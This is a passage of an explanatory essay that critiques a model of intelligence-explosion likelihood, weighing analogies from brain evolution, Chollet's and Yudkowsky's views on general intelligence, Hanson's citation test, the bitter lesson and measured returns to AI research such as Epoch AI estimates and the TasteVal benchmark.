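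How strongly the result supports a simple algorithm also depends on whether intelligence evolved separately in the two groups. If it did, evolution found at least two workable designs, and such designs may be fairly common once a brain has enough neurons. But biologists still debate whether the neocortex and the pallium are new inventions or elaborations of a structure that both groups inherited. Pyramidal cells, the most abundant neurons in the mammalian cortex, are also common in the pallium and come from an early vertebrate ancestor. Any difficult evolutionary step before that ancestor would have helped both lineages, so comparing them could not reveal it. Octopuses have advanced cognition but share no brain structures with birds or mammals, which suggests that this shared inheritance is not essential.

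Even a strong link between neurons and intelligence would not settle both of the module's questions about difficulty. Suppose each doubling of the neuron count adds the same amount of intelligence, a logarithmic relationship that AI Impacts uses as an illustration. The next gain is then straightforward because it takes only twice as many neurons, but ten gains take about a thousand times as many, and twenty take about a million times as many. The number of neurons needed grows exponentially, which fits Rice and Martin's definition of "strongly increasingly difficult". The same finding could therefore be evidence for easy improvements at HLMI and against an intelligence explosion afterwards.

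### A larger primate brain

After readers commented on the post, a member of the MTAIR team wrote that the module should also have included the crux of whether the human brain is a scaled-up version of a more generic mammalian or primate brain. In most mammals, neurons get larger as the brain grows, so a bigger brain gains relatively few neurons. Primate brains, however, can add neurons roughly in proportion to size, and humans have about three times as many as chimpanzees. On this view, our ancestors gained much of their extra ability by growing more of what other primates already had.

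One reader found this plausible for the parts of the brain that handle the senses and emotions, but doubted it for language and mathematics. Both use recursion, the placing of a structure inside another of the same kind, as when a clause contains a clause that contains a third. As far as this reader knew, other animals either can't do this or manage only a level or two. The reader also cited an argument that the cerebellum, a densely packed structure at the back of the brain, helps explain human language and tool use. AI Impacts reports that the mammalian cerebellum expanded along with the rest of the brain and, according to recent findings, plays a role in human cognition. Its cells and organisation differ greatly from those of the cortex, so if it contributes to language, very different tissues can support similar abilities.

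An animal that can hold one clause in mind and one that can hold four might differ only in capacity, so a leap in behaviour doesn't prove a leap in design. The neuron count doesn't rule one out either. Yudkowsky assumes that humans differ from other primates by whole complex adaptations, and describes a chimpanzee as a smaller brain with earlier software. He still expects rapid progress, because he thinks a few such additions can be enough. The crux therefore mainly divides people who expect progress to come from scale and people who expect it to come from a missing insight. Resolving it might provide almost no evidence about whether improvements are easy or hard.

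### Von Neumann and the local optimum

The third node begins with differences between people. The mathematician John von Neumann had the same basic brain design as everybody else, yet his intellectual abilities were far above average. Stimulants, psychedelics and changes of mood sometimes improve performance, and a few people have reportedly gained abilities after brain damage. If human cognition were at a local optimum, where every small change makes things worse, these crude interventions should almost always do harm. Rice and Martin treat all this as evidence that small, random changes can produce large improvements.

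Von Neumann's abilities are less direct evidence than they seem of how easily the human design could be improved. Yudkowsky argues that no individual can have complex mental machinery that other people lack. If an ability needed ten genetic components and each occurred in half the population, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, too few for selection to favour the components strongly. In his view, people therefore all have the same machinery, with minor variations and occasional missing pieces. If so, part of von Neumann's advantage may have been that he had fewer missing pieces, which would show how well the existing design can work but give little evidence of how easily it could be surpassed. He was also one of the most able people among billions, so his existence doesn't show that a typical random change helps.

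The inference from drugs has a different problem. Evolution optimises reproductive success, and intelligence has costs. A simple model makes the consequence clear. Suppose a brain with *n* neurons brings a benefit of *a* × ln(*n*) and costs *c* for each neuron, so that

fitness = *a* × ln(*n*) − *c* × *n*

Fitness is highest when *n* = *a*/*c*, even though another neuron would still improve thinking, because the neuron's drawbacks would cancel that benefit. Energy use is one such drawback. According to AI Impacts, mammalian neurons in a given brain structure use about the same energy whatever their size, so doubling their number roughly doubles the energy needed. Similarly, a stimulant may improve concentration but disrupt sleep or reduce appetite.

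On this explanation, evolution need not have overlooked easy improvements, but machines still have plenty of room to surpass the brain. In the model, if the cost per neuron falls to a tenth, the optimal number of neurons rises tenfold. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calculates that 90 minutes of electricity at that power costs about 0.6 cents. AI developers can afford far more. The trade-off is therefore only weak evidence that clever small changes are easy to find, but it is better evidence that the human level is not a natural ceiling.

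### Can minds be compared on one scale?

All three nodes assume that "more intelligent" has a definite meaning. The module's general priors include the question of whether it does, and Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, is the main source for the view that it doesn't. His November 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over every possible problem. He concludes that intelligence exists only relative to a particular problem. In his view, humans are specialised in being human, just as octopuses are in being octopuses. The human brain has built-in expectations about hands that grab and eyes on a moving head, so he doubts that it would survive for long in an octopus's body. He adds that children who grow up without human culture do not develop human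 intelligence, and that people with very high IQs don't gain correspondingly exceptional power.

In his reply, Yudkowsky accepts the theorem but argues that it doesn't matter here, because most of the problems it averages over have no pattern, while the real world is full of patterns. He illustrates this with two rules for predicting coin flips. The first always gives heads a 73% chance. The second, Laplace's rule of succession, uses the earlier flips, giving heads a chance of (*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2) after *M* heads and *N* tails. The table applies both rules to about a hundred flips.

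| Sequence | Fixed rule | Laplace's rule | A person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% heads, random order | 73% | 72.5% | Close to 73% |
| 7% heads, random order | 73% | 7.8% | Close to 7% |
| Heads, tails, tails, repeated | 73% | 33.7% | Nearly certain of each flip |

Laplace's rule is almost as good as the fixed rule where the fixed rule is perfect, and much better elsewhere. A person can also recognise the repeating pattern. Yudkowsky argues that methods can be more or less general in this sense, and that humans are more general than octopuses because they can drive cars, fly aircraft and walk on the Moon. He compares the inference from von Neumann to concluding that humans can't reach the Moon because the cleverest chimpanzees don't build rockets. We can't tell from the variation within a species how far other designs can go.

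The reply answers the argument from the theorem, but it doesn't establish a single scale of intelligence. Its coin example uses rules that are each at least nearly as good as their predecessors everywhere, and most pairs of minds don't compare that way. An octopus is better than a human at controlling eight arms on the seabed, so ranking it below a human requires a judgment about which tasks count. Yudkowsky points out that only humans have nuclear weapons, and he doesn't mind if Chollet calls the gap between humans and octopuses something other than intelligence.

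Massive modularity would support Chollet's side. This is the hypothesis that the mind consists of many systems, each specialised for one kind of problem, with little or no general capacity. The ferrets and echolocating people count against the strongest versions, but using them both here and in the neuroscience node counts the same evidence twice. Even a thoroughly modular mind could be improved upon one module at a time.

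### From "no single scale" to an upper limit

In the module, someone who thinks that minds can't be compared by generality ends up answering that intelligence has an effective upper limit near the human level. Rice and Martin consider this a more likely reason for that answer than a physical barrier. But the conclusion doesn't follow, as some invented scores show.

| | Mathematics | Vision | Planning |
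|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| System X | 9 | 2 | 6 |
| System Y | 9 | 6 | 7 |

Whether X is more intelligent than the person depends on the weights. With equal weights it averages 5.7, but if vision counts for 60% and the others for 20% each, it scores 4.2. Chollet has this situation in mind. Y beats the person under any set of weights, which we can see without a common scale. The writer Kevin Kelly, whose argument The New Atlantis endorses, makes the same mistake as the model when he infers that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has no single dimension.

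A real upper limit would need a further premise, such as that every important ability has a ceiling near the human level, or that gains in one ability always bring losses in another. The mistake greatly changes the results. Martin and Eth's three software conditions for an intelligence explosion gave a 34% chance when each had a 70% probability. Someone who is 70% sure that minds can't be compared, and who lets the model turn this into a 70% chance of an upper limit, would get about 15%, even though they don't believe in any particular barrier.

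Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject a single scale of intelligence without placing a cap on AI near the human level, which shows that the two positions can be held separately. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are very many goals and environments, and no neutral way to weight them, so any overall score is arbitrary, and a different but equally plausible formula will give a very different result. They expect AI to be superhuman in some areas, subhuman in others, and capable of errors that few people would make. They think humans will probably keep some advantages as long as their architecture differs from that of machines.

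Their argument is a more serious problem for the outputs about difficulty. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that intelligence can't grow exponentially unless there is a quantity to plot on the vertical axis. Measuring the cost of each further "unit" of intelligence also requires such a quantity. A different choice of unit could make the logarithmic relationship between neurons and intelligence linear. A modeler who accepts this would have to restate both outputs in terms of something measurable, such as the cost of reaching a given level of performance on AI research tasks.

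### Uneven ability in current systems

Evidence from 2026 fits the description of strange intelligence well, although individual weaknesses have not lasted long. ARC-AGI-3, a test from Chollet's organisation ARC Prize, puts an AI system into unfamiliar games without instructions, so it has to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve every game. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. The best score among earlier leading models was 0.5%, according to R&D World. In July, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* contrasted GPT-5.6's poor result with how easily the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic can refute a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős.

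In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software, which carries forward only the notes the model selects. It reached 99.9% with software that also preserved its hidden reasoning between steps. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ARC Prize revised five of its metrics after publication. Oddly, Astra scored higher on the standard software with no reasoning (35.2%) than with a low level of reasoning (17.5%).

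Attempts to summarise all this in one number have run into the problem that Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) compares two composite indexes. The research group Epoch AI's index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks, placed Astra clearly first. The testing firm Artificial Analysis's index gave it the same score as GPT-5.6 Sol and put it below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Both indexes are reasonable, but only Epoch AI's shows Astra as an advance.

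### What Chollet holds now

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) seeks a measure for comparing AI systems with each other and with humans, whereas Chollet had earlier simply denied that minds can be compared. It defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, allowing for its built-in knowledge, its experience and how much the tasks require it to generalise. The range of tasks keeps part of his earlier view, since a system's score still depends on which tasks somebody includes. ARC Prize accordingly defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

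Chollet also has a different argument for an upper limit. In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, the blogger Alex Towell quotes a post in which Chollet compares increasing intelligence to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller. In this view, learning efficiency has an optimum, and further improvements close to it are marginal. According to Towell, Chollet thinks humans are already close. Minds can therefore be compared, but there is still a limit near the human level. The module's route from "no single scale" to a limit doesn't capture this combination.

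Astra's results are some evidence against it. In the runs that preserved its reasoning, the model at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected humans to stay ahead of AI in this kind of efficiency. But the count covers only experience within the game, whereas Chollet's definition also takes into account what a system knew beforehand, and Astra had far more training than any player. ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. Chollet did say, according to Pixel Magazine, that progress had been twice as fast as he predicted, and he brought his forecast for AGI forward.

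An optimum for learning efficiency would not limit everything an AI system can do, and the limit that matters for an intelligence explosion is the one on what a system can do in practice. Chollet treats speed, memory and recall as separate advantages, and argues that people can get most of them through tools. Towell replies that a person can store 500 variables in a notebook but can still think about the relations between only about seven at a time. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, handles thousands of interacting parts together, and decades of human work with computers had not solved the problem of predicting those shapes. If Towell is right, machines could learn no more efficiently than people and still do far more with what they learn.

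## Machine learning, the history of AI and human science

Rice and Martin take their other three analogies from things people have built or organised. Machine learning is the closest of these to HLMI, and the one where the two sides most often interpret the same event in opposite ways.

### An app written by GPT-3

In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 wrote a small working app from a short description in English. Yudkowsky noted that OpenAI had not trained it specifically for this task, and claimed "a substantial victory" for his model of AI over Hanson's. The two had argued since 2008 about whether one AI project could suddenly pull far ahead of the rest of the world.

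Rice and Martin take the argument to be about scaling. GPT-3 is a fairly unstructured network with no component written for building apps, so its success suggests that capability and generality rise very quickly with more computing power or minor changes to the algorithm. A reader of their post thought Yudkowsky was making a different point. Hanson had expected advanced AI to be immensely complex, built by many projects that trade modules and ideas, whereas Yudkowsky had expected a relatively simple program that one team could write and that would learn its many skills from data. MTAIR's reply accepted this account and treated simplicity as one way improvements could be easy.

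But a simple program can still be hard to improve if each further skill takes vastly more data and computation. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) describe GPT-3 as basically a scaled-up version of GPT-2. The app is therefore good evidence that simple designs can learn many skills, but much weaker evidence that the next improvement will take little data and computation.

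*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of about 700 pages of their debate, found no clear prediction by Yudkowsky that simple architectures would generalise widely. It credits him with dismissing Cyc, a hand-built database of facts that Hanson considered promising. It finds him badly wrong about computing power, since he had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as intelligent as a human's. From 2012 to 2020, the computation used in machine learning runs doubled every six months, and most of the gains depended on that increase.

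### Hanson's citation test

Yudkowsky had made a similar claim about AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games. Hanson replied that one large advance should change our view of AI progress about as much as one large earthquake changes our view of earthquakes, and that two in a row would be stronger evidence.

Hanson (2018) proposed a test in *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness?* If progress in machine learning comes in unusually large jumps, a few papers should collect an unusually large share of the citations. He noted that citations in most fields follow nearly the same curve once each paper's count is divided by the average for its field and year, and he expected recent machine learning to fit the curve too. In the module, an ordinary citation pattern is evidence that improvements are hard.

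Citation patterns look alike in almost every field, which makes the test easy to run but also weak, because the patterns may reflect how researchers cite more than how discoveries arrive. Hanson himself noted that citations might depend only on how an advance ranks within its field, and ranks have the same distribution everywhere. He thought this unlikely and suggested patent values as a more direct measure. Suppose an ordinary citation pattern has a probability of 95% if improvements are hard and 80% if they are easy. Finding it would lower the probability of "easy" from 50% to only about 46%.

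On his wiki page *Lumpiness*, Rice raises a different doubt, that many small insights could accumulate with little visible effect until one crosses a threshold and the system suddenly becomes much better. A reader of Hanson's post gave the example of the first nuclear bomb, for which many improvements each added nothing to the explosive yield until together they took it from zero to 22 kilotons. In such a case, the citations would look ordinary despite the jump.

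In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson makes a broader case that doesn't depend on citations. He says that most innovation consists of many small things, and that big ideas usually need many small complementary ones before they work. His example is the best locomotive at each date since about 1800, where the largest jumps make up a small fraction of the total improvement. He accepts that AlphaGo was a jump, but says it was no larger than others in 70 years of computing.

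### Has anyone found the key insight?

Another reader of the module objected that the node "machine learning exhibits easy marginal intelligence improvements" conflates whether a handful of insights leads to HLMI with whether researchers already have those insights. Someone who believes both will expect current systems to improve easily as they grow. Someone who thinks a handful of insights would be enough, but that researchers don't have them yet, will regard current systems as a dead end. Both expect rapid progress once the insights are in place.

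The objection changes how much a disappointing record in machine learning should count as evidence. Suppose a person starts with a 50% belief that improvements at HLMI will be easy, and that if they are hard, there is a 30% chance that today's systems would look easy to improve. If the person puts that chance at 90% in a world where improvements at HLMI are easy, then learning that today's systems are hard to improve should lower the 50% belief to 12.5%. If the person puts the chance at only 50%, because the insight may be yet to come, the belief should drop only to 42%. The MTAIR team mostly agreed with the reader, and added that a jump need not come from a breakthrough, since some people expect a minor change, such as an adjusted training setting, to be enough.

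### The bitter lesson

The module draws on the history of AI through *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). Sutton argues that in 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation have beaten methods built on human knowledge by a large margin. He says researchers build in their own knowledge because it helps in the short term, but general methods overtake theirs as computing power grows. Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched through possible moves and countermoves, so faster hardware let it look further ahead.

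Rice and Martin infer that if more computation reliably produces better systems, improvements are probably easy. This is reasonable for the next improvement, because a developer can buy more computation. But the same history can support the opposite conclusion about a long series of improvements. Eth and Davidson report that the computation used to train the most powerful systems has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. If every year had brought an equal gain, the tenth gain would have required about 260,000 times as much computation as the first. Improvements whose requirements grow like this meet Rice and Martin's definition of "strongly increasingly difficult", as in the logarithmic example for neurons.

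The lesson may also depend on past conditions. Eth and Davidson suggest that methods relying on computation did better because computation grew exponentially while the number of researchers grew much more slowly. If AI systems took over the research and hardware stayed fixed, research labour would be the abundant input, and methods that depend on careful design could become competitive again.

Sutton doesn't regard language models as a clean example of the bitter lesson. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he agreed that they use massive computation but said that they also rely on a great deal of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. For readers who share this view, GPT-3's success may be weaker support for the bitter lesson. Those who have already counted GPT-3 as evidence under machine learning would also be double-counting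 it if they included it here.

### Science and organisation

In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky described science as a core trick of human civilisation. People with the same brains as their ancestors adopted a better method and soon had much greater control over nature. If one insight about method could do so much, AI systems might also find insights that suddenly make them more capable.

The argument is about practical ability, since human brains did not improve. It also relies on treating science as a single innovation. Experiments, printing, instruments, mathematics and universities may each have contributed, which would make the rise of science more like Hanson's example of locomotives.

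A related argument starts from the limits of human organisations. Yudkowsky notes that researchers have to communicate in slow, imprecise language. Wei Dai, a writer on AI and decision theory, argues that human organisations stop growing when the cost of coordinating their members outweighs the benefit of adding more. This limit is called the Coasean ceiling, after the economist Ronald Coase. A group of ten people has 45 pairs who might need to talk, and a group of a hundred has 4,950. Members also have their own interests, so somebody has to monitor them. Copies of one AI system could share memories and goals, which would let them work together efficiently at a much larger scale.

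Rice and Martin also give the main counterargument, which is that early, fairly unintelligent AI systems are free of these human limits too, so developers may get the benefits before HLMI arrives. In that case, the advantage over human organisations would be real but wouldn't produce a jump. A jump would require something that stops weaker systems from using the advantage. For example, copies might be able to share information from the start but lose track of long projects until they reach a certain level of competence.

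### Past changes in economic growth

Hanson prefers to compare AI with the arrival of farming and of industry. The economy grew much faster after each. In a passage quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he writes that if the pattern continues, a transition lasting roughly a decade will probably come within the next few centuries. The economy may then double every few months or faster, compared with about every fifteen years now.

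Yudkowsky objects that such comparisons can't settle the dispute because each side picks different past events. Hanson groups AI with farming and industry, while Yudkowsky groups it with the appearance of human intelligence, which was far more abrupt by the standards of what came before. Both groups have too few examples for statistics to decide between them, so the dispute depends on what caused the earlier changes and whether AI shares those causes.

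People who agree on the reference class can still get different results. Before adjustments, MTAIR's takeoff module produces doubling times of days to weeks from the same two transitions. Shortening the doubling time from fifteen years to three months is a 60-fold acceleration, while shortening it to two weeks is a 390-fold one.

### Minds, experiments and factories

The bottleneck output represents whether progress depends mainly on the intelligence of current systems or on things they cannot speed up. Chollet, who regards intelligence as specialised, argues that a mind can improve only together with its senses and its environment. He compares tuning the brain alone to speeding up the conveyor belt in a factory and expecting the whole line to produce more. The researcher Ben Garfinkel argues that "doing science" is not a single task. Making better computer chips, for example, involves designing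 them, obtaining materials, and planning and building factories.

Garfinkel's example applies mainly to hardware. Better training methods or data can improve an AI system on the chips it already has, without anyone building a factory first. But software research has bottlenecks too. Rice and Martin imagine a simulated brain running a million times faster than normal. Every computer it used would seem a million times slower to it.

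However, a better researcher may need fewer experiments. Eth and Davidson list several ways AI systems could get by with less experimentation: catching bugs before a run, choosing more promising ideas, stopping a run once the important result is in, and learning more from each result. AI systems could also rely on small trials. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of its computation.

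Training time is another possible obstacle, since the largest runs take months. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into 20 months. If each takes 75% as long, they fit into eight months. But developers would have to use some of their efficiency gains to shorten runs, which leaves less for building better systems.

### Measured returns to research

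Eth, who co-led MTAIR, and Davidson tried to measure directly what MTAIR had used the analogies to estimate. Their central quantity, *r*, is the number of times software doubles in capability or efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Each software doubling then takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort as the one before. If AI systems do the research and each doubling of software doubles their output, the time per doubling is multiplied by half that factor each time, so progress accelerates when *r* is above 1.

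The estimates below come from Epoch AI. The last two columns follow from the formula.

| Area | Estimate of *r* | Effort per doubling, relative to the last | Time per doubling, relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 2.38 | 119% |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 1.88 | 94% |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 1.64 | 82% |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 | 1.54 | 77% |
| Boolean satisfiability (a type of logic problem) | 3.5 | 1.22 | 61% |

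These figures show a problem in the module. If a doubling counts as one gain, effort grows exponentially in every row, so according to the module, improvements are "strongly increasingly difficult" in all five areas and an explosion should be impossible. Yet progress would slow down only in chess. Exponential growth in difficulty does not stop the loop if the effort per doubling grows more slowly than the research capacity that each doubling adds, which here means by less than a factor of two.

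Eth and Davidson consider computer vision the most relevant area, where the estimate has a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. They raise their overall guess to between 1 and 4 because the figures leave out most new capabilities and improvements made after training. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had a growing supply of hardware for experiments. They give a software intelligence explosion a 30% to 60% chance if hardware is fixed and AI does all the research. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) extends the work and gives about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one.

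Ho and Whitfill (2025), two researchers at Epoch AI, think the evidence can't yet support much confidence. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, they point out that counting papers in one field misses ideas borrowed from others. The residual connections in many language models, for example, draw heavily on work in computer vision. They also use OpenAI's growth in staff and computing to estimate returns, and get an *r* of about 0.96. If research needs computation as well as labour, adding AI researchers alone achieves less. In one standard model, computation accounts for two thirds of the research input, so the relevant returns fall to a third of their original value. The estimate for computer vision drops from 1.4 to about 0.5, and all their estimates are then below 1.

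The usual reply is that better software also reduces the computing each experiment needs, so fixed hardware can run more experiments. Efficiency gains do allow more research if small trials predict large systems well, but if researchers have to test ideas near the scale of the newest systems, the experiments grow along with the systems and use up the computing saved. Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning researchers different amounts of computing to see how much they discover with less.

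Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) adds that most of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better data, and that much of the measured efficiency gain may come from a few changes that help more at larger scales. These scale-dependent gains would be hard to repeat on fixed hardware.

### How well AI chooses experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) directly tests the claim that better minds need fewer experiments. It gave AI models eight open-ended research problems, such as selecting training data or training a small language model. The model under test only designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, ran the experiments. Each run had 40 hours on one H100, a chip used to train AI systems. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each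 problem served as the baseline.

The main measure is the compute multiplier. A model that needs 20 hours of computation to reach a score that took the expert 40 has a multiplier of 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37, so on these problems, at least, better judgment replaces a good deal of experimentation. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then.

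The quality of the final results, measured against the experts' scores, grew much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no acceleration. The two trends are compatible because progress on a problem usually slows during a run. Suppose an expert reaches 90% of their final score after 20 hours and spends the next 20 on the remaining 10%. A model that is always ten points ahead matches the expert's final score in half the time, so its multiplier is 2 although its final score is only 10% higher. Whether AI research ability is now accelerating therefore depends on the unit of measurement, as it did for intelligence itself.

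The problems also suit AI systems better than much real research does. They come with a fast, reliable score, and when Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four problems, two models' multipliers fell by roughly half, though with so few problems neither drop was statistically significant. The models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a small improvement was more than chance. None of the models' 540 official submissions contained a component that was new to the literature, but neither did any of the human submissions, so this result reflects what the problems reward more than it reflects a human advantage.

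*TasteVal* doesn't cover the choice of which problems are worth solving, and it doesn't measure how much a better researcher improves the next AI system, which *r* describes. Jaffe and Sherburn nevertheless put their trend into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts AI development. The probability that better research judgment alone would produce runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call these naive extrapolations. The calculation assumes that the same trend in judgment holds in the leading laboratories, where experiments run in parallel on far more than one chip.
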